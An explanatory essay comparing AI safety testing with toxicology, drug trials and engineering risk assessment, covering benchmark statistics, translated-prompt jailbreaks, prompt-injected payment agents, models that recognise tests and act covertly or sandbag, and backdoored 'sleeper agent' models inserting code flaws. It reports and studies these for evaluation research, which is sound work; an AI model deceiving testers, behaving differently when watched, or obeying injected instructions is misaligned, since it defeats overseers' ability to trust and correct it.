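Repeated toxicity tests of the same chemical often give different results. The National Academies' *Variability* (2023) collects studies that measured this. Regulators sort chemicals into categories by how large a dose kills rats, and a repeat test generally puts a chemical in the same category only 50 to 60 percent of the time. Of 121 chemicals tested at least twice for cancer in rodents, 69 (57 percent) gave reproducible results. Results are more consistent in clear-cut cases. In the eye-irritation test on rabbits, repeat tests agreed 94 percent of the time for harmless chemicals and 73 percent for severe irritants, but the test couldn't reliably distinguish mild irritants from harmless substances. *Perspectives on Variability of In Vivo Toxicology Studies*, by Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, likewise concludes that replicability varies widely with the type of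 study and the complexity of the effect.

These figures make animal tests look worse than they are for setting limits, because a chemical near the border between two categories can switch categories after a tiny change in the measured dose. In one set of 94 chemicals, estimates of the lowest harmful dose mostly lay within a factor of about four of the average. An uncertainty factor of 100 leaves some room for an error of that size. AI developers mostly have no units in which to add such a margin, so they depend more heavily on the test being right.

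Agreement between animals and people is also imperfect. The National Academies' *Concordance with Human Data* (2023) cites a study of 221 toxic effects that 150 medicines had in people. For 70 percent of these effects, at least one animal species had shown harm in the same organ system. A Japanese study of 142 drugs found agreement in 48 percent of cases. The committee warned against generalising from either figure, because the researchers used whatever data were at hand instead of searching for studies systematically. Such studies also can't easily show how many warnings from animal tests were false alarms, because companies seldom give people a drug that badly poisoned animals.

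Test results carry over best where researchers know why they should. Bisphosphonates are drugs that strengthen women's bones after the menopause. To test them, researchers removed animals' ovaries, which causes the same loss of oestrogen as the menopause. All 11 studies that measured bone density found that the drugs increased it, as they do in women. Rodents and people renew bone in much the same way, and bone-density scans measure the amount of mineral in a given area of bone in both.

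In research on flame retardants called PBDEs, by comparison, exposed rats and mice differ from unexposed ones in how long they take to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. In children, each tenfold increase in exposure is associated with a loss of about 3.7 IQ points. Both findings suggest damage to the developing brain, but nobody can convert the animals' search times into IQ points.

Many AI evaluations are more like the rats' pool test than the bone scan. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that halving a model's score for offensive language does not necessarily halve the harm the model does. A lower score is still a good sign, just as the rats' behaviour in the pool is a reason to worry about children, but a developer can't use it to work out how much safer the model has become.

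Tests on human cells avoid the difference between species, but cells in a dish have no kidneys to remove a chemical and no bloodstream to carry it elsewhere (Kim and Choi, 2026, *Application of in vitro new approach methodologies data to chemical risk assessment*). A chemical may harm the cells only at concentrations that never occur in a person, or seem harmless in the dish and then build up in the body to much higher levels than anyone tested. Several regulators accept cell tests in place of animal tests for skin allergies and for skin and eye irritation, where the chemical acts where it touches the body and the rest of the body matters less. For cancer or damage to the nervous system, they use cell tests mainly as supporting evidence.

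Testing a language model on its own has a similar limitation if customers will connect it to other software, such as a company's email and payment systems.

### Predicting from similar chemicals, and similar models

Most chemicals have had few tests, so toxicologists often use read-across, which means predicting the toxicity of an untested chemical from tested chemicals judged similar to it. According to *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition*, read-across was the main way companies avoided new animal tests when registering chemicals for the EU's 2010 and 2013 deadlines.

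A similar structure is not enough to justify applying one chemical's test results to another. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has one more carbon atom than methanol, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness. The National Academies' *Background and Definitions* (2023) therefore treats structural similarity as only a starting point. Assessors should also compare the chemicals' physical properties and how the body breaks them down, and look for any feature that would greatly change the toxicity. Under the European Chemicals Agency's framework for presenting the case, a company might argue, for example, that the body converts both substances into the same compound, but it would need data to support this. Bartha requires this kind of link in any analogy.

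Toxicologists have also found better ways to judge how similar chemicals are. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* reports that similar reactions in cell tests often predict similar toxicity more reliably than similar chemical structures do.

Software can now do read-across on a large scale. *Artificial intelligence as the new frontier in chemical risk assessment* (Hartung, 2023) describes a program called RASAR that predicted the results of nine standard tests with 87 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of toxic chemicals and the percentage of harmless chemicals correctly identified. Repeating six of the animal tests gave only 81 percent. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* adds that repeat animal tests identified 69 percent of toxic substances, while the software identified 89 percent. Together these figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 15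 percent of harmless substances as toxic, about twice the repeat tests' 7 percent.

Thomas Hartung, who helped develop RASAR, works at a centre for alternatives to animal testing. He discloses that he receives a share of an industrial partner's sales of computational toxicology and holds stock options in two companies he advises. Alves, Borba and colleagues (2018) challenged the result in *Oy Vey!* soon after its publication. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung (2018) replied in *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* that the critics had judged the program as if it were an older kind of model. Food Packaging Forum's *computational method outperforms animal tests* reports that an official at the European Chemicals Agency called the work a good initiative but said that much scientific work remained. The developers scored the program against animal results, so the 87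 percent measures how well it predicts effects in animals, which are themselves an imperfect guide to effects in people.

AI developers use informal read-across if they update a model and assume that the old test results still apply. Under the standard for chemicals, they would have to explain what the update changed and why it should not affect the tested behaviour. Experience with cell tests also suggests a quick check, which is to give both versions the same few hundred prompts and compare their answers, rather than rely on how similar their training was.

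### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the prompts that testers might draw. The chance that it passes *n* independent prompts in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If the failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of passing 299 prompts is about 5 percent. So when a model does pass 299 prompts, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean result to 5 percent and solving for *p*:

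$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same rule of thumb gave the 6 percent bound for 50 rats without tumours.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to ask how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and a person who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If the model passes every request, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50 to about 7 percent. Now suppose that the rates in question are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The clean result is then almost as likely under one as under the other:

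$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

The probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44 percent, so the person has learned very little.

Kaur concludes that a clean benchmark result can be strong evidence against common failures, and that people who dismiss safety benchmarks are wrong about those. Rarer failures need larger benchmarks, which soon become impractical. If a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve its odds relative to a rate half as high. Yet a model that fails on 1 in 100,000 relevant requests would fail about 100 times in ten million. Animal tests tend to have the opposite weakness, in that they are good at detecting gross damage such as malformations but poor at detecting subtle effects on the developing brain.

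A failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful answer, but no number of clean results can show that it can't, because someone may find a prompt that the testers didn't try.

Testers also need fewer trials if each one is more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team gets harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and gets no harmful output, the result is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if a team gets harmful output from 90 percent of both kinds, its results don't help distinguish them.

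Kaur compares this stage of AI testing with medicine before the thalidomide disaster, when small trials without visible side effects were accepted as evidence of safety in drug approvals. Medicine responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims companies based on them. The parallel is strong for test size, because the same arithmetic applies to patients and prompts. But Kaur also requires that the test represent the conditions of use, and that a system pass it for a more general reason than having learned to pass. Drug makers can recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, although they have not always done so. AI testers, however, have to anticipate what users will type, including users looking for weaknesses.

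Most benchmarks make little attempt to show that their results carry over to systems in use. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 percent test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, while 79 percent rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only about a third state what they leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a failure rate on a benchmark an observed frequency, not a probability, because real users don't send requests in the same proportions as the benchmark. Suppose a model scores the same on two categories of harmful requests, refusing 95 percent in each. If the first category makes up 1 in 100 real requests and the second 1 in 10,000, the model will give a harmful answer in the first category once every 2,000 requests on average, and in the second once every 200,000.

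### Seventy-five English prompts

A small experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows how little one can infer from a clean result about anything outside the sample. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 4 percent by the 3/*n* rule. Gaikwad then used software to translate the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 translations (9.3 percent), with five to eight in each language.

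The two results don't conflict, because the 4 percent bound applies only to English requests like the ones he drew. Another 10,000 clean English prompts would have lowered the bound to about 0.03 percent, but it still wouldn't have applied to requests in Swahili.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Gaikwad acknowledges. He tested one model, and another AI model judged which answers were unsafe. In Yoruba, six of the seven unsafe answers came from 25 requests, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them. His significance test treats the 375 translations as independent trials, although they come from only 75 different requests. He says the figures are best read as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references that could make an attack more effective. They could also be too high if the judging model misclassified harmless Yoruba answers as unsafe. He claims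 only that a gap between languages exists in at least one current model, and the data support that reasonably well.

Gaikwad compares the gap with a failure in drug testing. From 1977 to 1993 the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so companies learned about doses and side effects largely from men. His more recent example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. In both cases the tests were sound for the people they included.

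The comparison works because, in both fields, results from one group can fail to hold for another. A drug trial in men predicts the effects on women only as far as their bodies respond to the drug alike, and a model's good behaviour in English protects Swahili speakers only as far as its safety training carries over to Swahili. Testing the omitted group is much easier for AI. Gaikwad's test took about two hours on an ordinary computer, whereas a drug company must recruit women and wait for results.

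Gaikwad goes further, claiming that automated testing can't discover a kind of harm missing from its list, and that people from other places and professions have to point it out. As a precedent, he cites a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines. Cryptographers had concentrated on whether anyone could break the mathematics, but almost all the fraud exploited faulty installation and careless procedures. Complaints after release may not alert developers to missing harms either, he argues, because databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English and are less likely to include harms to people outside English-speaking countries.

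Gaikwad says it would count against his argument if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as people who live with them do, if failures were spread evenly across languages and countries, or if incident reports picked up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. He presents his experiment as a first test of whether failures are spread evenly, and the uneven results favour his argument.

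But the experiment also provides some evidence against his bolder claim. Once someone had thought of trying other languages, an automatic translator and an automatic judge were enough to find the failures from an English list. Translating the list added no new kinds of harm, so the experiment couldn't show whether the list was missing any.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model responds to the text it receives, and that text may reveal that the model is being tested. The scenario may be too neat, the company may have an invented name, or the opportunity to misbehave may be implausibly convenient. If the model behaves better when it notices such signs, its test results won't carry over to ordinary use. A rat's liver, by contrast, does not work differently because someone is running a study. This difference is critical for any method that treats a test as a fair sample of behaviour.

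In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert behaviour became much rarer, but the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be undergoing a test. When the researchers strengthened this suspicion, the models acted covertly less often, and when they weakened it, covert behaviour increased. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

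The 3/*n* rule gives a weaker bound for ordinary use if an agent can recognise tests. For an agent with 3,000 clean runs, the bound is normally 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognised 90 percent of those runs as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, there is no bound for ordinary use. More testing of the same kind may not help either. Kaur points out that when a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that one decision, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

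Toxicology offers little guidance on whether test results carry over to use, but car regulation does. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly build tests from records of real work and monitor models after release. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting code deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the software. An AI model may learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can read its numerical weights as one reads a program.

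A model can also mistake a real situation for an exercise. An agent that believes it is attacking a simulated company might do things it would refuse to do to a real one. Teaching models to assume they are always being tested would therefore not reliably make them safer.

### Models trained to misbehave

Biologists study fruit flies and mice intensively because they expect much of what they learn to apply to other species. They call these animals model organisms, and AI researchers have borrowed the term for AI models deliberately trained to have a dangerous flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour often survived standard safety training. The experiment suggests that such training might fail to remove a hidden flaw of this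 kind, but it does not show how likely a model is to develop one by itself.

Biologists have reason to expect similar results in flies and humans because the two share many genes inherited from common ancestors. A deliberately corrupted AI model shares its design and most of its training with ordinary models, but its flaw has a different origin. Medical research suggests that this matters less when the artificial cause works in the same way as the natural one. In the bisphosphonate studies, researchers also created the condition artificially, and the results carried over well because removing the ovaries causes bone loss in the same way as menopause does. Results have carried over less well in pain research. According to a review of 374 animal studies of cannabis-related painkillers, described by the National Academies, the animal models used in such research do not represent the patients.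 By the same reasoning, AI researchers will learn more about natural flaws from a model that acquired its flaw through ordinary training pressures, such as rewards for work that only looks correct, than from one they trained to react to a date.

A planted flaw is still useful for checking the tests. Toxicologists use positive controls, substances already known to cause the effect they are testing for. If a laboratory can't detect harm from a known poison, its failure to find harm from a new chemical is weak evidence that the chemical is safe. Even toxicology laboratories don't always do this well. A survey of positive controls for tests of harm to the developing nervous system found faulty designs and inadequate results.

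Corrupted models could serve the same purpose for AI, and might supply the rates used in Kaur's calculation. If a team of testers finds the planted flaw in 18 of 20 corrupted models and wrongly reports a flaw in 2 of 20 sound ones, its detection rate is about 90 percent and its false-alarm rate about 10 percent, as in Kaur's illustration. These measurements would give researchers a reason to take the team's clean results seriously, at least for flaws about as hard to find as the planted ones.

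Animal research also shows how observers can misinterpret behaviour. In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes, and some reported that the animals were combining signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings and found that Nim was largely repeating signs his teachers had just made. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, risks similar errors. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, attributes human traits to models too readily, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

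The comparison depends on ape-language and AI researchers being in similar positions, not on apes and language models being alike. Both groups have seen a striking performance, have a strong interest in what it means, and have too few checks on other explanations. Terrace checked what the teachers had done just before Nim signed. The equivalent for AI is to check the prompt. If a model deceives someone in a test after being instructed to achieve its goal at all costs, researchers should repeat the test without that instruction before concluding anything about what the model is inclined to do.

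Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that safety doesn't always depend on the interpretation. A chimpanzee that copies its teacher hasn't learned a language, but an agent that deletes a company's files does harm even if it is copying a villain from a novel. A single reproducible case shows that the model can do this. Summerfield and colleagues' warning applies more strongly to claims about how often models will misbehave, or what would motivate them to do so in new situations. For those claims, AI researchers can run controls that Nim's teachers couldn't, by repeating the same conversation a thousand times and changing one sentence.

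## What happened when engineering risk methods were tried on AI

Engineers assess the risk of a nuclear meltdown without causing one, by working out which combinations of failures could lead to it and how likely each combination is. Several groups have now tried this kind of analysis on AI, partly because tests can't show what a model will do in situations the testers never set up.

The analysis can reveal hazards that people would otherwise have missed, make the assessors' reasoning easier to follow and criticise, or produce accurate numbers. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as the nuclear industry found.

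### Chains of events

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a chain of events is to end in harm. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Engineers start from a failure, such as a burst pipe, and draw an event tree of what could happen next. They may also start from the disaster and draw a fault tree of everything that could have caused it.

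Here is an invented example. A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and criminals send the agent 50 emails a year with hidden instructions to pay a false account. The agent obeys 2 percent of them. An automatic filter misses 10 percent of the resulting payments, and the accountant misses 20 percent of those that get past the filter. The expected number of thefts is

$$50 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02 \text{ per year}$$

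or one every 50 years. Halving any of these numbers halves the risk, so the company can buy whichever improvement is cheapest.

Writing out the chain also shows that the 10 percent has to be the filter's miss rate for payments the agent was tricked into making, not for fraudulent payments in general. If the filter runs on the same model as the agent, an email that tricks the agent may well get past the filter too. With a miss rate of 80 percent, the company would expect a theft about every six years.

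Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but their early estimates of overall risk were still controversial. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full assessment of this kind for American power reactors, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had also drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator mistakes, when regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open, coolant escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted.

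### A workbook for assessing AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed attempt to apply the method to AI. They see two main obstacles. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. It may also fail in ways that nobody designed into it. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

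They therefore made three changes. Engineers usually start by listing components, but assessors using the new method start by classifying an AI system's features: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors imagine each feature at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both competence, such as skilful manipulation, and incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis. They can also look at pairs of features that are dangerous only in combination.

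The next change extends the chain of events beyond the machine into society. For example, a diagnostic system may be slightly biased against one group of patients. The small harms add up with use, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors adapt their habits to the software, until the group gets worse care everywhere. Wisakanto and colleagues list such mechanisms so that assessors look beyond the first faulty diagnosis.

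Their third change concerns uncertainty. Assessors choose broad bands instead of exact probabilities, and record their evidence, assumptions and reasons for each choice. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and estimate again.

All this takes place in a spreadsheet. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds below one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the spreadsheet collects the results in a report card.

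The probabilities can come from tests, monitoring of systems in use, theory or expert judgment. Suppose assessors want to know how likely it is that someone will get round a model's safety training, and testers have got past one filter in 30 percent of attempts. The assessors would treat that figure as partial evidence, adjust it for how closely the test resembled the situation in the chain, and record their reasons. They would then combine it with estimates for the other steps, such as the chance that anyone misuses the model at all. Those estimates are often not based on any test. If an assessor knows the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product can range over a factor of 1,000.

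The report card's scoring is also conservative, which makes systems hard to compare. When several scenarios concern the same group of features, the spreadsheet shows the highest risk level among them, and a team that still disagrees after discussion uses its highest estimate. This keeps a serious danger from being hidden in an average. But adding scenarios can then raise a system's score and never lower it, so one model may look more dangerous than another because its assessors thought of more scenarios.

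So far the trial has mainly produced the tool, a spreadsheet that was an alpha version in initial user testing at the time of the paper. Experts from hazardous industries reviewed drafts, and they particularly liked breaking scenarios into steps, recording uncertainty, and reasoning both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues call validating risk estimates "a significant hurdle", and accept that different assessors may not reproduce the same absolute numbers. They defend the method by arguing that even rough estimates with stated reasons are a better basis for decisions than merely calling a catastrophe "plausible".

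### A model of AI-enabled cybercrime

Wisakanto and colleagues covered many risks roughly, while others have modelled one kind of risk in more detail. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as both setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is. They criticise published work on AI for usually doing only one of these. Developers measure what an AI model can do, but those measurements are an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Producing that output also requires information about attackers, victims and defences that no test of the AI model can provide.

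Several of the same researchers, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, then built such models for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state spies stealing secrets. For each they calculate

$$\text{expected annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

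They estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving between machines and copying data out. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and they assume that an attacker has to succeed at all of them. Small improvements at each step can therefore make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack has ten steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the attack succeeds 35 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 95 percent, the attack's success rate rises to 60 percent.

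The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using police reports, company data, news coverage and case studies. This was difficult because attackers seldom publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. To estimate how each factor would change as AI improved, the team measured AI's ability with two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking exercises and the other of 40 real software flaws, and asked experts what it would mean for criminals if a model could solve a particular task.

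Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to make estimates for a single scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files, steal copies and demand a ransom. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed the results and then estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out this procedure. It says that asking for all four answers is meant to reduce overconfidence, and notes that the nuclear industry also relies on this kind of expert judgment.

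The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI tasks got harder. Experts far from the group's average should perhaps have been less sure of themselves, but for some, distance from the average was almost unrelated to the width of the range they gave (the correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38). One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

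A few high estimates also dominated the total. The average increase in risk was higher than at least three quarters of the results. Removing one or two pessimists could therefore change the headline figure a great deal, and nobody knows whether the pessimists were right.

Human experts were too slow and expensive to use for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower estimate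 for a harder task, which was inconsistent, because it had been told that an AI able to solve the harder task could solve all the easier ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models show more expected damage when attackers use the best AI of October 2025 than when they use none. They show a decrease for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason is that the language model thought current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other has nothing to do with crime. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fit a curve whose mean depends on the lowest possible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest possible value *b*:

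$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack without AI costs the victim at least $10,000, most likely $20,000 and at most $210,000, with a mean of $50,000. The language model estimates that the same attack with AI costs at least $10,000, most likely $25,000 and at most $40,000. The most likely cost has risen, but the mean has fallen to $25,000 because the maximum is much lower. Murray and colleagues found that the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, and that this helped to produce the apparent fall in risk.

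They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and describe them as a starting point for criticism. They also list what the models leave out, including any response by defenders and entirely new kinds of attack. The estimates have not been compared with later losses. The language model's estimates were compared only with those of the human experts, who, as Murray and colleagues say, might all be far from the truth.

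### Looking for failures of control

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, identifies hazards without needing probabilities. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it because some accidents happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. For each control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to take it, not take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for what might cause each dangerous case.

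Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a bank's software and an employee approves them. Approving a faulty change is dangerous, but so is failing to approve an urgent security repair. The agent may also keep a temporary password for months after the job is finished. Analysts who ask why the employee might approve a faulty change may find that she sees only the agent's own summary of its work. A list of component failures would probably omit this problem, because nothing is broken.

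*From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023) was an early attempt to find out whether such methods would suit AI developers. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry and asked for their first reactions to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis, an older method in which engineers list how each part could fail and rank the failures. The researchers concluded that both methods could give useful structure to disjointed and inconsistent work, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine learning business. The interviews took place before developers had detailed safety frameworks, and they covered people's opinions of the methods, not the results of using them.

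Simon Mylius applied an engineering method, STPA, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He started with a published safety case about an AI agent working inside an AI company. Safety cases are structured arguments of the kind that British nuclear operators submit. From the scenario in this one, he derived a list of unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could come about. He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. This is direct evidence that the method can be applied to current AI, but it is one analyst's work on one hypothetical system. He was also working from an existing safety case, and a second careful reading by any method might have found some of the same gaps.

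### Evidence for each kind of success

Some evidence, mainly Mylius's example and experts' opinions of the spreadsheet, suggests that these methods find additional hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to examine how many hazards their method covers and how consistent its users are. A fair test would give two teams the same AI system and the same number of days, with one team using STPA or the spreadsheet and the other discussing what could go wrong. The researchers would then have to check which of the listed hazards were real, because a team can always lengthen its list by including everything it can imagine. The same caution applies to the *Reactor Safety Study*, since a long enough list of accidents is likely to include one that resembles the next accident.

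There is better evidence that these methods make reasoning clearer, mostly from the cybercrime model. Because Murray and colleagues had separated the factors, they could see that their experts disagreed mainly about the number of attackers and the size of the losses, and could trace a puzzling fall in risk to the way a language model had set its ranges. Neither problem would have been visible if the nine experts had only called the risk "moderate" or "high". But all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on one would not resolve the disagreement. No one has yet shown that people make better decisions after reading such a model.

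There is no evidence yet that these methods produce accurate numbers. One way to get evidence is hindcasting, in which assessors apply a method using only what people knew at some past date and compare the result with what happened afterwards. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this for future research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a good case. Assessors who had not heard about the attack, who may be hard to find, could receive a description of OpenAI's test as it stood in June. Others could then check whether the assessors listed agents finding a way to communicate, and what probability they gave it.

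Ordinary cybercrime happens often enough for researchers to check predictions against actual losses. If a model predicts that ransomware losses among small companies will double, insurers' records should eventually show whether they have, although a change in defences could produce the same figures. Catastrophes are too rare to check this way. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 percent, and if it is 1 in 100, the chance is still 90 percent. Researchers would learn more from checking the early steps in the chain of events that leads to harm. In the invented example of the AI agent that pays suppliers, the company expects a theft only once in 50 years, but it can test in an afternoon how often the agent obeys a hidden instruction.

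### Thresholds for risk and for capability

The lack of accurate numbers is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI by setting a limit on risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. In Britain, for example, regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that AI developers should set risk thresholds too, but still rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

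They prefer risk thresholds in principle because harm is what society cares about. An ability may be harmless if few people want to misuse it or if good defences exist, so a developer that considers only whether harm is possible may set its capability threshold too low. Limits in common units, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently. Without them, it might spend heavily on reducing one and neglect a larger danger from the other. If a company has to state its limit in advance, it also can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk was acceptable all along.

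However, a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much safety measures may cost, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right to decide this than companies do. But they are cautious mainly because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base a decision on them alone.

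They therefore propose using risk thresholds indirectly. A company decides how much risk is acceptable, models how a particular ability could lead to harm, and then works out how capable an AI system can be before the risk exceeds the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check a new system against it without estimating the risk again. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether plants need new equipment.

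In the earlier example, one of 200 would-be weapon makers succeeds every 50 years on average without AI. If society will accept at most one additional success per century, a model may multiply their chance of success by at most 1.5. The developer would then look for the test score that corresponds to that uplift. But if there are 2,000 would-be weapon makers, the permitted uplift is only 1.05, which no practical trial could distinguish from no effect, and if there are 20, it is 6. It is easy to be wrong about their number by a factor of ten, and that error would move the threshold either to one that almost any model might cross or to one that perhaps no current model does.

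This supports Koessler and colleagues' advice that a risk threshold should inform the choice of a capability threshold without determining it. It also shows that a company that uses a risk threshold this way still relies on unreliable estimates. The company makes the estimate once, when it sets the capability threshold, instead of every time it releases a model. Outsiders then have more time to criticise the estimate, but an error will affect every later decision until somebody corrects it.

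Touzet and colleagues draw a further lesson from nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine estimates of probability with firm requirements that apply whatever the estimate. For instance, an engineer may have to show that a plant would survive a particular accident, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues want similar requirements for the worst AI risks, but admit that nobody can yet give such guarantees for systems whose workings are so hard to inspect. They recommend research on AI that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, AI developers who adopt these industries' methods of estimating probability will lack the guarantees that accompany them.

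### Margins of safety

Engineers also deal with uncertainty by leaving a safety margin. A rope that breaks at 1,000 kilograms may have a legal limit of 200, in case it is worn or someone jerks the load. This margin resembles the uncertainty factor in toxicology. It works for ropes because strength and load are measured in the same units and engineers have tested many ropes until they broke.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, calls for safety margins as well as risk modelling. Companies that sign it define levels of risk by what their models can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include an appropriate safety margin, which should allow for later improvements in the model, tests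 that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people may get round. The code gives no number or formula for calculating the margin.

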